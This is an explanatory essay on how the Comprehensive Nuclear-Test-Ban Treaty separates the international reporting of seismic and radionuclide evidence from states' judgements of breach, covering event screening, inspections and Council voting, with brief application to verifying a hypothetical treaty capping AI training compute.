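# Reporting evidence and judging breaches: the nuclear test ban's division of labour and its use for AI treaties

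## What does it mean to separate reporting from judging?

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans nuclear explosions everywhere, for any purpose. An organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of sensors that can detect such explosions. It sends governments the data and its own analysis. Governments, not the CTBTO, decide whether an event was a nuclear test and whether a country has broken the treaty.

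The word "verification" usually covers both reporting evidence and judging breaches. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research, quoted in NTI's online tutorial *Nuclear Testing*, describes it as gathering and analysing information "to make a judgment about parties' compliance or non-compliance with an agreement". Under the CTBT, international staff gather the information and do much of the analysis, but states make the judgment. Anyone designing a treaty to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would have to decide whether to divide the work the same way, with an international body collecting evidence about the use of computing power and states judging what it proves.

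### A treaty not yet in force

Under Article I, as printed in CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), each party promises never to set off a nuclear explosion, whether to test a weapon or for any other purpose. It must also prevent such explosions anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, and it may not cause, encourage or take part in them elsewhere.

The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996, and it opened for signature on 24 September. Seventy-one states signed that day, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). According to a CTBTO factsheet (2026), 188 states had signed by July 2026 and 179 had taken the later step of ratification, by which a state accepts a treaty as binding.

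Article I nonetheless binds none of them yet. The treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 states in its Annex 2 have ratified, and nine of those have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed either. Annex 2 lists the states that took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, and that appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's lists of countries with nuclear power or research reactors. The rule ensures that none of these 44 states can stay outside a treaty that binds the others, but it also lets any one of them keep the treaty from taking effect.

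The United States signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature, but in 1999 the Senate rejected ratification by 51 votes to 48. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. That left 35 of the required ratifications in place, down from 36. In a declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the 2025 conference on bringing the treaty into force regretted "the absence for many years of any further progress" among the holdouts. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. Tests have nonetheless become rare. CTBTO counts 10 occasions since the treaty opened for signature, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the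 five decades before.

The treaty provides for three organs, but because it has not entered into force, only a provisional version of the third is at work today. The Conference of the States Parties would bring all parties together once a year. The Executive Council, with 51 elected member states, would vote on inspections and consider complaints about compliance. The Technical Secretariat would be the permanent international staff. The provisional secretariat belongs to a Preparatory Commission, which the signatories created in November 1996 to prepare for the treaty's entry into force. CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission* explains that a plenary of all signatory states heads the commission. People usually mean this interim body when they say "the CTBTO". It has nearly 300 staff and spends about $130 million a year.

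The Conference and the Executive Council have never met, because CTBTO can establish them only once the treaty is in force. On-site inspections, in which an international team would search the area of a suspected explosion, also cannot take place until then. The treaty's reporting system has therefore operated for decades without the bodies meant to make collective judgements.

### The sensors and the people who read them

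The reporting side rests on the International Monitoring System (IMS), a planned network of 337 facilities in 89 countries: 321 stations and 16 laboratories. The stations use four technologies. Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations record waves travelling through the ground, the oceans and the air. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive material. CTBTO gives the state of construction at the end of 2025:

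| Facilities | What they record or test | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | Shock waves in the ground, as a continuous feed | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | The same, on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic stations | Sound waves in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound stations | Sound in the atmosphere too low for human hearing | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide stations | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 80 | 73 |
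| Radionuclide laboratories | Samples from the radionuclide stations | 16 | 14 |

That makes 307 certified facilities out of 337, or 91 per cent. This figure slightly overstates the network's condition, because certification means that a facility has met the technical requirements, and a certified station can still break down. In 2025 the secretariat made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had stopped working properly or might soon do so. Coverage is also thinner for radioactive noble gases, which can seep out of an underground explosion. Of the 40 systems planned to detect them, 26 were certified. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported in August that funding problems threatened the monitoring work.

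The states that host the stations own and operate them under the secretariat's authority, which might give them an opportunity to tamper with the data. *Putting the CTBT into practice* (Coxhead and Jepsen, 2009), a briefing for the verification research group VERTIC, describes two protections. The stations add a digital signature to their data at the source, and many stations overlap in coverage, so an event missing from one station's record would still appear in the records of neighbouring stations.

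All the data go to the International Data Centre (IDC), the part of the secretariat that processes them and sends both the raw data and its analysis to every signatory. For a suspected test, states receive a location, time, depth and magnitude within hours. National data centres, usually existing institutions such as a country's earthquake institute or radiation monitoring agency, receive the IDC's output and advise their own governments on it. Coxhead and Jepsen note that each state chooses how much effort to put in. One centre may only read the IDC's bulletins, while another reanalyses all the raw data.

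Leaving judgement to states assumes that they can assess the evidence, but many have had little means of doing so. Since 2022 the CTBTO has run a programme to give every signatory a working national data centre, and by the end of 2025 it had helped 17 states set one up or revive one, most recently Latvia and Somalia. A government without such a centre has the same legal right to the data as the United States or Russia, but in practice it will rely on someone else's analysis.

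### Six steps from a signal to a response

Seismologists describe their work as a sequence of questions. The version printed in CTBTO Spectrum, the organisation's magazine, begins with whether "a particular station" detected anything and ends with which country carried out the test. The National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a technical review for the United States, also runs from detection to attribution. Scientists can reasonably end there, but a treaty then requires a legal step and a political one. With the finer technical stages grouped together, there are six steps: measuring, characterising, identifying, attributing, finding a breach and deciding on a response. North Korea's underground explosion of 2013 can illustrate each.

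*Measuring* comes first. Instruments at scattered stations recorded ground motion as separate signals, each with a time and a strength. At this stage, nobody has shown that the signals came from the same event.

*Characterising* means working out which signals have a common origin, and then where and when the event took place, how deep it was and how strong. For the 2013 explosion the monitoring system narrowed the origin down to an area of about 180 square kilometres. Physics Today's *A new era of nuclear test verification* adds that signatory states had the first data on location and magnitude in roughly an hour, before North Korea announced the test. These are estimates with error margins, and they would be just as true of an earthquake. (Usage differs: the National Academies keep the word "characterization" for a later stage, the study of a suspected explosion's yield and nuclear nature.)

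*Identifying* is the step at which someone says whether the event was an explosion and, if so, whether it was nuclear. Seismic waves help a good deal with the first question, but CTBTO's *International Data Centre* says that waveform data "cannot reliably indicate" whether an explosion was nuclear or conventional. Scientists agree that only radioactive material proves an explosion was nuclear, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's 2009 Nuclear Test*. But the particles or gases may take weeks to drift to a station, and some experts think that deep burial can keep them in the ground altogether. Earthquakes about as strong as a small test happen many times a day, and Coxhead and Jepsen consider picking the suspicious event out of that background a greater daily difficulty than detecting it.

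*Attributing* an event means concluding who was responsible. In 2013 this was easy, because the explosion took place under North Korean soil and North Korea claimed it. An explosion in the open ocean would be harder to attribute. The treaty allows inspections in areas that belong to no state and directs inspectors to gather, as far as possible, facts that might help identify a violator.

*Finding a breach* is a legal conclusion. North Korea's 2013 explosion did not violate the CTBT, because North Korea had never signed the treaty and the treaty was not in force for any state. CTBTO therefore writes that North Korea has "breached the norm" against testing. Had the treaty been in force with North Korea as a party, the matter could have gone to the Executive Council, which is responsible for addressing whether non-compliance has occurred.

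*Deciding on a response* is the last step, and it is political. Article V would let the Conference suspend a state's rights under the treaty or recommend collective measures to the other parties. The Conference or, in urgent cases, the Council could also take the matter to the United Nations. None of these measures was available in 2013, but governments still condemned the test. States can respond without a finding of breach, as they did then, and they can also do nothing after agreeing that a breach occurred.

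### A question of fact before a question of law

The treaty leaves governments to make the final judgement on what happened, as well as on whether it was illegal. Paragraph 18 of Part I of the Protocol, which has the same legal standing as the treaty itself, provides that the IDC's products are without prejudice to "final judgements with regard to the nature of any event", and leaves those judgements to the states parties. Whether an event was an earthquake, a mining blast or a nuclear explosion is a matter of fact, and belongs to the identifying step.

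Coxhead and Jepsen also write that the treaty leaves judgement to states "at a technical as well as political level". They contrast it with nuclear safeguards and the ban on chemical weapons, where an international agency makes the technical assessment itself. If a state asks the IDC's experts to help it identify the source of an event, the Protocol treats the resulting analysis as that state's product. Two governments can therefore draw opposite conclusions about an event's source from the same bulletin, and no international official is responsible for telling either of them that it is wrong.

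Reporting and judging are not completely separate. The word "final" leaves room for provisional judgments, and the IDC does run numerical tests to screen out events that look like earthquakes or seem to have another harmless cause. Inspectors would come even closer to judging. The purpose of an inspection is to clarify whether a nuclear explosion has taken place in violation of the treaty, and the team's report must contain its "factual findings". If a team drilled into a cavity and found fresh fission products, it would in effect have established that the event was a nuclear explosion, whatever the Council later said.

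The factual and legal conclusions are separate, and each can stand without the other. North Korea's explosion was a certain fact, but it did not violate the CTBT. Conversely, two states might accept every measurement of a very small experiment and still disagree about whether the treaty bans it. CTBTO's *Overview of the verification regime* interprets the ban as applying at any yield, but the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. Identifying who set off an explosion also does not by itself establish who breached the treaty. A government that knowingly let another country set off a device on its territory would have failed in its duty to prevent the explosion, even though it did not set off the device itself.

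People tend to merge the steps in political argument. When President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting nuclear tests, which both deny, his accusation covered what had happened and who had done it, and also implied wrongdoing. An outsider assessing such an accusation has to separate these parts and ask what evidence supports each.

An AI treaty would need the same care. Suppose states agreed to cap the compute used to train a model, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). Meters could record how much electricity a data centre draws. From that and other records, analysts might estimate how many chips had been running and for how long. Somebody would then have to determine whether the chips had been carrying out a training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a model from data, or only answering customers' queries. The remaining steps would be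 to establish who ordered the run, whether it broke the limit, and what the other parties should do about it. At which of these six steps should an AI verification body stop?

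## What does the International Data Centre report, and where does it stop?

The International Data Centre (IDC) measures and characterises events, and helps identify them. North Korea's first nuclear test, on 9 October 2006, is a good example of how it handles an event. Pearce, then head of the IDC section that analyses the data, recorded in *North Korea* (2007) what the centre sent to governments and when.

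### From a station to a bulletin

A primary seismic station continuously sends its record of ground motion to Vienna. At least 97 per cent of the data should arrive within five minutes of being recorded, according to *CTBTO* (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012), a handbook chapter written mostly by IDC staff.

Software then looks for signals in the noise. It compares the average strength of the motion over about one second with the average over about a minute, and records a detection when the ratio passes a set level. Another program groups detections from different stations that could have a common origin, then searches for the place, depth and time that best fit the arrivals.

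The first automatic list uses only primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations. For each event on that list, the IDC requests data from auxiliary stations within 30 degrees (roughly 3,300 kilometres) of the preliminary location, and from more distant ones that probably recorded the event. It then repeats the calculation twice as more data come in.

| Product | Time after the event | What it adds |
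|---|---|---|
| Standard Event List 1 | 1 hour | Automatic locations from primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations |
| Standard Event List 2 | 4 hours | Auxiliary seismic and infrasound data |
| Standard Event List 3 | 6 hours | Data that arrived late |
| Reviewed Event Bulletin | 2 days | Corrections by human analysts |
| Standard Event Bulletin and Standard Screened Event Bulletin | Shortly after the reviewed bulletin | Automatic screening results |

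These times for the lists and the reviewed bulletin are CTBTO's. Routine work may take longer than the stated two days. Coyne and colleagues gave a target of 48 hours once the treaty enters into force and 10 days during provisional operation.

In 2006 more than ten primary stations detected the North Korean explosion, and the first automatic event list went out within two hours. It located the explosion within an area of nearly 2,500 square kilometres. Because governments were keenly interested, the secretariat rushed out the reviewed bulletin late on 11 October. By then, data from auxiliary stations had helped shrink the area to less than 1,000 square kilometres, the maximum the treaty would let inspectors search.

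Human review changes much of the automatic output. Analysts work through the third automatic list event by event, search for events the software missed, and then check the result. Graham and Le Bras, in *Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics*, found that about half the automatic events never reached the reviewed bulletin. Analysts retimed 47 per cent of the signal arrivals in the events that did, and the share of missed events they added was about 17 per cent.

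An event normally enters the reviewed bulletin only if at least three primary stations detect it and their signals together reach a minimum weight under a points system. Between 2000 and 2020, analysts saved 818,394 events to a broader list, and 666,465 of them met this stricter rule. The bulletin can therefore omit faint signals, such as those recorded near China's Lop Nor test site in 2020.

In most years since 2009, the reviewed bulletin has contained between 34,000 and 39,000 events. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham's *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB* counts 34,849 for 2024, or about 95 a day. Nearly all are earthquakes or mining blasts, and no government has time to study each one.

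### How event screening works

Once the reviewed bulletin is ready, automatic event screening removes events that look harmless. Anderson, Patton and colleagues (2011), in *Sources of Error and the Statistical Formulation of Ms*, describe this as a statistical test that starts by assuming the event has the characteristics of an explosion. The software drops the event only if the measurements make that assumption hard to sustain. Keeping an event therefore means only that the data did not rule out an explosion, which is much weaker than showing that there was one.

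The designers deliberately made the screening test keep many harmless events to reduce the chance of discarding a nuclear explosion. Anderson and colleagues think wrongly discarding one could have consequences as serious as loss of life through military provocation.

Screening applies only to events with a body-wave magnitude of at least 3.5. For each event, the software tries to compute scores from several tests. Under the rule that Villagrán and colleagues set out in 2025, a single score above zero is enough to screen an event out.

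An event clearly deeper than about 10 kilometres must be natural, because nobody can carry out a nuclear test that far underground. Some of the best evidence of depth comes from waves that travel upwards, bounce off the surface and reach the station after the direct wave. The longer the delay, the deeper the event. For many events, though, the evidence does not settle the depth, and the IDC fixes it at the surface, as it did for the 2006 explosion. *Recovery of low-magnitude seismic events before the July 29, 2025, Kamchatka megathrust earthquake* (2026) attributes this practice to internal rules meant to protect the monitoring mission. The reported depth of an event fixed at the surface cannot show that the event was natural.

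**Body waves and surface waves.** Coyne and colleagues considered the comparison of body-wave and surface-wave magnitudes the most effective test in use at the IDC. The body-wave magnitude, mb, measures waves that travel through the Earth's interior. The surface-wave magnitude, Ms, measures slower waves that travel along the surface, with periods of about 20 seconds. At the same mb, a shallow earthquake produces stronger surface waves than an explosion does. Deep earthquakes also produce weak surface waves, so the magnitude test has to be used together with the depth test.

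The comparison needs a dividing line. Koch, in *Re-examination of Surface Wave Magnitude Estimates for the North Korean Event*, gives the one that the IDC applied in 2009:

Ms = 1.25 mb − 2.2

The IDC screened an event out if its Ms lay above this line by more than the allowance for measurement error. North Korea's nuclear test of May 2009 very nearly met that condition. The IDC measured an mb of 4.5, which puts the line at about 3.4, and an Ms of 3.6. The explosion was on the earthquake side of the line, and only the error allowance kept it from being screened out. Koch, working with Germany's national data centre, found usable surface waves at more stations, which raised the average Ms to 3.74. With the additional data, the old rule might have screened out the test.

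The North Korean tests led to a rethink, and Neil Selby and two colleagues recommended a line with a slope of 1. The revised line is:

Ms = mb − 0.64

In *Toward Joint Hypothesis-Tests Seismic Event Screening Analysis*, Anderson and Selby (2012) put the average Ms − mb for explosions at −1.4, with a variance of 0.15 between events. These figures help explain where such a line falls. They imply that about one explosion in forty would lie above the revised line, before any allowance for measurement error.

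Anderson and Selby also proposed a change in how the test handles error. Averaging over many stations cancels out noise at individual stations, but it cannot cancel an error that affects all of them, such as a wrong assumption about the local rock. Their test statistic keeps the two apart, with n as the number of stations:

Z = (Ms − mb + 1.4) / √(0.15 + 0.1/n)

For the 2009 nuclear test, they used an Ms of 3.687, an mb of 4.62 and 27 stations, which gives a Z of about 1.2. An explosion would produce surface waves at least that strong about 12 per cent of the time, so the screening test does not rule out an explosion. With the commonly used error estimate, the probability falls to almost zero and the software would discard the event, even with the better slope.

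A hypothetical event shows how the choice of line can change the screening result. Suppose the IDC records an event far inland with an mb of 4.8 and an Ms of 4.2, fixes its depth at the surface, and allows 0.1 for measurement error. The event is large enough for screening, and only the magnitude test can produce a score. On the 2009 line, the threshold is 1.25 × 4.8 − 2.2 = 3.8. The event's Ms is 0.4 above that, which is more than the allowance, so the IDC screens the event out. On the revised line, the threshold is 4.8 − 0.64 = 4.16. The Ms is now only 0.04 above the threshold, which is within the allowance, so the IDC does not screen the event out.

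The IDC also uses a hydroacoustic test for events at sea. An underwater explosion would send clear sound signals through the ocean, so the absence of such signals is evidence against an explosion. A fourth test compares different kinds of wave at stations fairly close to the event. The software still computes this score, but the IDC no longer uses it because Working Group B, the Preparatory Commission's forum for verification experts from signatory states, decided that using it made the IDC more likely to screen out an explosion.

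The tests sort events into four categories. Villagrán and colleagues' percentages for 2024 give these approximate numbers:

| Category | Rule | Share of events | Number | In the screened bulletin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not considered | mb below 3.5 | 37.7% | 13,100 | Yes |
| Insufficient data | No test produced a score | 18.0% | 6,300 | Yes |
| Screened out | At least one score above zero | 29.9% | 10,400 | No |
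| Not screened out | At least one score, none above zero | 14.4% | 5,000 | Yes |

The Standard Screened Event Bulletin therefore still contains about 70 per cent of the reviewed events. Most remain because they were too small to test or had too little data for the tests. Even the category "not screened out" held about 5,000 events in 2024, a year in which no country announced a nuclear test. On 9 October 2006 the category held ten events, including the North Korean explosion, and the bulletin did not label any of them as nuclear.

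Screening also works least well on small events, which are the ones a government hiding a test would most want it to miss. It screens out about 95 per cent of the largest events but only about 45 per cent of the smallest eligible ones. Between body-wave magnitude (mb) 3.5 and 4, 38 per cent of events lack the data for any score. North Korea's first nuclear test was only slightly larger, at mb 4.1.

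### Categories for radioactive samples

Radionuclide results follow a slower timetable, because the material must first drift to a station. CTBTO puts the automatic report at least two days after it arrives, and the version reviewed by experts about three days after staff or machines collect the sample. The reviewed report sorts samples of airborne particles into five levels:

| Level | What the sample contains |
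|---|---|
| 1 | Natural radioactivity at normal concentrations |
| 2 | Natural radioactivity at unusual concentrations |
| 3 | Man-made radionuclides at concentrations typical for the station |
| 4 | One relevant man-made radionuclide at an unusual concentration |
| 5 | Several such radionuclides, at least one of them a product of nuclear fission |

The scale for radioactive xenon, the noble gas that matters most here, is shorter. Level A means the station detected none, level B means the amount was within the station's usual range, and level C means it was abnormally high.

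These levels rank samples by how unusual they are. A Level 5 sample is strong evidence of a release of fission products, but the release could have come from a reactor or a reprocessing plant. Coyne and colleagues write that experts can tell such releases from those of an explosion. The treaty lists ratios between fission products among the measurements available for screening. A certified laboratory can also analyse the sample again to confirm or correct the finding.

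The sample also does not show where the material came from, so the IDC uses weather data to trace the air back from the station to the areas it could have crossed. A government can then compare those areas with the location the IDC gives for a suspicious seismic event.

### What the Protocol lets states ask for

Part I of the Protocol, which CTBTO publishes with the treaty, sets out the IDC's duties. Under paragraph 16, the centre must "receive, collect, process, analyse, report on and archive" monitoring data. Paragraph 17 leaves the detailed procedures and screening criteria to an operational manual.

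Paragraph 18 reserves final judgements to states. It also requires the IDC to show numerically how far each event meets the screening criteria, so a government can see when an event only just passed or failed. However, Villagrán and colleagues note that the IDC's secure website displays a score of zero where the software could not compute one, so readers can mistake a missing score for a measured zero.

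The United States reads the reservation in paragraph 18 broadly. An American commentary on the treaty, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, states that IDC analysis is not an "authoritative statement regarding the source of an event". On this reading, decisions at the IDC or elsewhere in the organisation also cannot constrain a party's own judgement on compliance.

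Under paragraph 19, the organisation or any party can request a special study, in which experts examine an event's data in depth to improve estimates such as its location or magnitude. Paragraph 20 gives every party "open, equal, timely and convenient access" to all the data, raw or processed, so any party can check the IDC's account of an event against the original recordings.

Paragraph 20 also covers the work in which IDC staff come closest to judging a particular event. A party can ask them for expert technical analysis of an event's source and supply its own data for them to use. The analysis is free if it takes a reasonable amount of effort. The result counts as the requesting party's product, but every other party can see it, including one that the requesting party is building a case against.

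National event screening is more private. Under paragraph 21, a party can give the IDC its own screening criteria, which the IDC must apply automatically and free of charge. The Protocol requires the IDC to send the results to that party and has no provision on sharing them with others. A government that thinks the standard criteria discard too many events can have the IDC apply different ones every day. Under paragraph 22, it can also have the IDC install software that the party supplies to measure features not included in the operational manual.

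Some countries already classify seismic events themselves. Mulwa's *Systematic Seismic Events Discrimination Methods at the Kenya National Data Centre* describes a step-by-step procedure built from tests that are quick and relatively easy to use. *The application of multi-criteria synthetic method in classification of DPRK events*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues at China's national data centre, combines several criteria to classify events in North Korea. Both countries can reach conclusions that differ from the standard bulletin without the IDC's agreement.

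### The judgement inside the thresholds

Whoever set the screening thresholds had to judge how much risk of discarding an explosion was acceptable, and how many harmless events governments should have to look through in return. Seismologists can estimate both error rates, but the right balance between them is not a scientific question.

States make that choice collectively. Their experts were already discussing the screening criteria in June 1998, as the UN's *Report of the IDC Technical Experts Meeting on Event Screening* (1998) records. Working Group B later dropped the regional test, and Anderson and Selby prepared their 2012 proposal for the same group. Both worked at institutions that design nuclear weapons, Anderson at Los Alamos in the United States and Selby at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The Preparatory Commission, which must draft the IDC's manual, tries to decide by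 consensus but can settle matters of substance by a two-thirds majority if that fails.

The screening criteria remain interim until the Conference of the States Parties gives them final approval at its first session. Selby (2015) called them "experimental provisional" in *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion* and added that scientists did not fully understand why the magnitude test works.

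Even so, setting a threshold is different from judging an accused country. States agree the rule before an event happens, and the software applies it to every eligible event, whoever's territory is involved. No official has to decide after an event whether a powerful government's explanation is believable. Negotiators had quarrelled over how much analysis the IDC should do, and a rule fixed in advance gives its staff some protection from repeating that quarrel in each new case.

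That protection is weaker for decisions that analysts make event by event. For example, they decide which automatic detections are real, and they can add an event to the broader list because it is of particular interest. *Prediction of the Kamchatka July 29, 2025, earthquake* (2026) explains that the last automatic list should not contain more events than the IDC's staff can review. So a threshold that looks purely scientific may partly reflect how many analysts the organisation can afford.

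Governments may also pay less attention to screening than its place in the treaty suggests. In 2025 the IDC had 117 subscriptions to the reviewed bulletin and only 15 to the screened one, and its training courses for national data centres did not cover the screening categories. Some subscribers no doubt apply their own tests to the reviewed bulletin. For them, the IDC's most influential decision is which signals together count as an event, and it makes that decision before any screening.

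## Who decides that the test ban has been broken?

Any government can conclude from the IDC's data that another country has tested a bomb, and can announce it immediately. Once in force, the treaty would also let states judge suspected breaches together, in the Executive Council and the Conference of the States Parties. The secretariat would supply evidence and carry out inspections, but it would have no vote at any stage.

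A government and the Council could reach different conclusions about the same event. The United States has argued that the Council would not decide whether a state had complied. Whether that is right depends on what the Council would do.

### One complaint, day by day

Suppose the treaty is in force and two parties, Ardia and Belmar, are on poor terms. At noon on 1 March, monitoring stations record a shallow event in Belmar's mountains. Automatic screening does not remove it, and Ardia suspects a nuclear test.

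*Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo 2024), a study for the Open Nuclear Network, describes three formal ways for Ardia to seek an explanation. Ardia can write directly to Belmar, which must answer within 48 hours. It can ask the Director-General, who heads the secretariat, for any relevant information the secretariat holds. Or it can have the Council put the question to Belmar, in which case the answer should reach Ardia within 96 hours and every other party is told of the question and the answer. If Ardia then gets a further answer through the Council and still finds it unsatisfactory, it can call a Council meeting. The Council could recommend penalties at that meeting without any inspection.

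States "should, whenever possible" seek clarification first, but Ardia may go straight to requesting an inspection if it explains why. The request must rest on data from the International Monitoring System, technical information from Ardia's own satellites and sensors (its national technical means), or both. This seems to rule out a request based only on a defector's story. Ardia must also give the event's estimated place and time, with margins of error, and specify an inspection area no more than 50 kilometres across.

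The request must contain all the data it is based on. Chalmers and Wingo point out that a government with secret evidence may not want to reveal how it collects intelligence, and that others may not understand or trust what it does share.

Suppose Ardia writes to Belmar on 3 March, dislikes the answer and requests an inspection on 6 March. If everyone takes all the time that the treaty text published by CTBTO allows, the case runs as follows:

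| Date | Step | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, noon | Ardia asks Belmar for an explanation | None |
| 5 March, noon | Belmar answers | 48 hours after the question |
| 6 March, noon | Ardia requests an inspection | None |
| 6 March, 6 p.m. | The Director-General passes the request to Belmar and asks for its explanation | 6 hours after the request |
| 9 March, 6 p.m. | Belmar replies to the Director-General | 72 hours after that inquiry |
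| 10 March, noon | The Council votes to approve | 96 hours after the request |
| 12 March, noon | Inspectors reach Belmar's point of entry | 6 days after the request |
| 4 April | Inspectors send a progress report | 25 days after approval |
| 7 April | Last chance for the Council to stop the inspection at this stage | 72 hours after the progress report |
| 9 May | The inspection ends, unless the Council extends it | 60 days after approval |
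| 18 July | Latest possible end | Up to 70 days more |

The inspectors must arrive within six days of the request, not of the vote. If the Council uses its full 96 hours, they have only two days left to get there, so the secretariat starts preparing as soon as it has a valid request. Speed matters because some traces of a nuclear explosion fade quickly, as the State Department noted in its article-by-article analysis of the treaty, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*. The analysis adds that a state in Belmar's position also has reason to reply promptly, since a thorough answer might persuade the Council that no inspection is needed.

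Belmar may not refuse an inspection that the Council has approved. It can restrict access to sensitive sites of up to four square kilometres each and 50 square kilometres in total, but must then make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance by other means. The inspection team can have at most 40 people in Belmar at a time, except during drilling, and none of them may be Ardian or Belmari. Ardia can propose an observer. Belmar may refuse the observer, but the inspection report must record the refusal.

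### Thirty votes out of fifty-one

The vote on 10 March needs 30 members in favour, a threshold the negotiators agreed on after a long dispute. Africa has ten seats on the Council, as does the group made up of North America and Western Europe. Latin America and the Caribbean have nine, and South-East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East have eight. Eastern Europe has seven, as does the group covering the Middle East and South Asia. The three largest groups together have 29 votes, one too few, so Ardia needs support from at least four of the six regions.

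No member has a veto, but some states would probably never leave the Council. Each region must fill at least a third of its seats with states chosen for their relevant nuclear capabilities and for criteria such as how many monitoring stations they host or how much they contribute to the budget. The American analysis of Article II, also published by the Federation of American Scientists, expresses confidence that the United States would serve continuously.

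The treaty is less clear on whether a Council member can vote in its own case. The accuser and the accused "may participate in the deliberations" without voting. Read literally, this denies both a vote, even if they sit on the Council. The American analysis discusses the rule only as a way for states outside the Council to be heard. The difference could change the outcome of a close vote involving a major power.

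Later decisions have different thresholds:

| Decision | Votes needed | If the votes fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Begin an inspection | 30 in favour | No inspection |
| Stop it after the progress report | 26 for stopping | It continues |
| Drill for radioactive samples | 26 in favour | No drilling |
| Extend it beyond 60 days | 26 in favour | It ends |
| Keep it going when the inspectors recommend ending it | 34 for continuing | It ends |
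| Most other matters of substance | 34 in favour | No decision |

The treaty counts these votes against the Council's full membership, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no. Twenty-two members can therefore prevent an inspection without voting against it. Once an inspection has begun, abstentions help it continue, because opponents need 26 votes to end it after the progress report.

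The Council also needs fewer votes to send inspectors than to act on most of what they find. It could approve Ardia's request with 31 votes, receive a damning report two months later, and fall short of the 34 votes needed to recommend penalties. But Chalmers and Wingo quote the National Academies' concession that Council members may demand so much evidence that they never approve an inspection.

### Facts from inspectors, conclusions from the Council

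Paragraph 62 of Article IV lists what the inspectors must report: what they did, their "factual findings", how far Belmar cooperated and how much access it gave them. Inspectors who disagree with their colleagues can attach their own observations to the report.

Belmar sees the draft and has 48 hours to comment. The Director-General must adopt Belmar's proposed changes "wherever possible" and attach its comments in any case. According to the American analysis, this wording lets the Director-General reject changes that are wrong or misleading. The Director-General sends the final report to every party and also circulates laboratory results, relevant monitoring data and the two governments' own assessments.

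The inspectors could report that they had found radioactive xenon underground and that Belmar had kept them out of one valley for nine days. According to the Federation of American Scientists text, they could not say that Belmar had violated the treaty. The treaty does not expressly forbid them to say so, and they may include other details relevant to their purpose, which is to clarify whether someone carried out an explosion "in violation of Article I". But under paragraph 62 their report is meant to be factual, and paragraph 65 gives the question of compliance to the Council.

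Under paragraph 65, the Council reviews the report and the other material and "shall address any concerns" about whether non-compliance has occurred. It must also address any concern that Ardia abused its right to request an inspection. Instruments could not settle some of the questions before the Council. For example, Belmar might admit the explosion but say that an armed group caused it in a province the government had lost. The Council would then have to consider whether Belmar still controlled the area and whether it had done enough to prevent the explosion.

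Paragraph 41 of Article II also requires the Council to consider any concern that a party raises about possible non-compliance, even if there has been no inspection. The Council must consult the states involved, and it can ask one of them to correct the situation by a deadline. If that is not enough, it can notify all parties, take the matter to the Conference or recommend measures under Article V.

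### Penalties for violators and for false accusers

The Conference, where all parties have a vote, decides on the heavier penalties. It must first try to reach consensus. If it fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting.

If a state misses the deadline for fixing a situation "raising problems with regard to its compliance", the Conference may restrict or suspend the state's rights under the treaty. Those rights include voting and taking part in the exchange of monitoring data, according to the American analysis of Article II. The Conference cannot expel a member, but it can suspend a state's rights without first finding that the state carried out a test. If Belmar ignored a request to open the closed valley, the Conference could suspend Belmar's rights while governments still disagreed about what had happened there.

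The Conference may recommend collective measures for a breach of the basic ban that could damage the treaty's purpose. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article V*, from the same State Department analysis, explains that these measures could include sanctions but that the Conference cannot impose them. Each government would decide whether to take part in them.

The treaty also allows referral to the United Nations. It does not name a UN body, but American officials expected the most serious cases to go to the Security Council, where five states have vetoes. Chalmers and Wingo cite Jonathan Tucker, a specialist on biological weapons, who judged that the veto makes a similar route under the biological weapons ban "effectively inoperative".

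Ardia also cannot take Belmar to the International Court of Justice on its own, because Article VI requires the parties to a dispute about the treaty's application or interpretation to agree before it goes there. The Council or the Conference could ask the court for an advisory opinion on a legal question, but only with authorisation from the UN General Assembly.

The Council can penalise a false accuser more quickly than a violator because it doesn't need the Conference's approval, whereas it can only recommend that the Conference suspend a violator's rights. If the Council rejects an inspection request as frivolous or abusive, or stops an inspection for that reason, it can make the accuser pay for the secretariat's preparations. It can also suspend the accuser's right to request inspections or to serve on the Council. These powers would reassure governments that feared harassment by inspection,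 but they might deter a small state with a weak but honest case from requesting one.

### Does only a state's own judgement count?

President Clinton gave the American view in his message to the Senate, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1997): "Determinations of compliance with the Treaty rest with each individual State Party". In its analysis, the State Department describes the secretariat as "not empowered to recommend or state any conclusions" about compliance with the basic obligations. It interprets paragraph 41 to mean that the Council should address compliance concerns "as opposed to actually deciding" whether a state has complied.

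The treaty supports the American position on the secretariat. Article II lists the secretariat's verification work in detail, including running the data centre, analysing data and supporting inspections, but the list does not include deciding whether a state has breached the treaty. The division between paragraphs 62 and 65 also supports this position.

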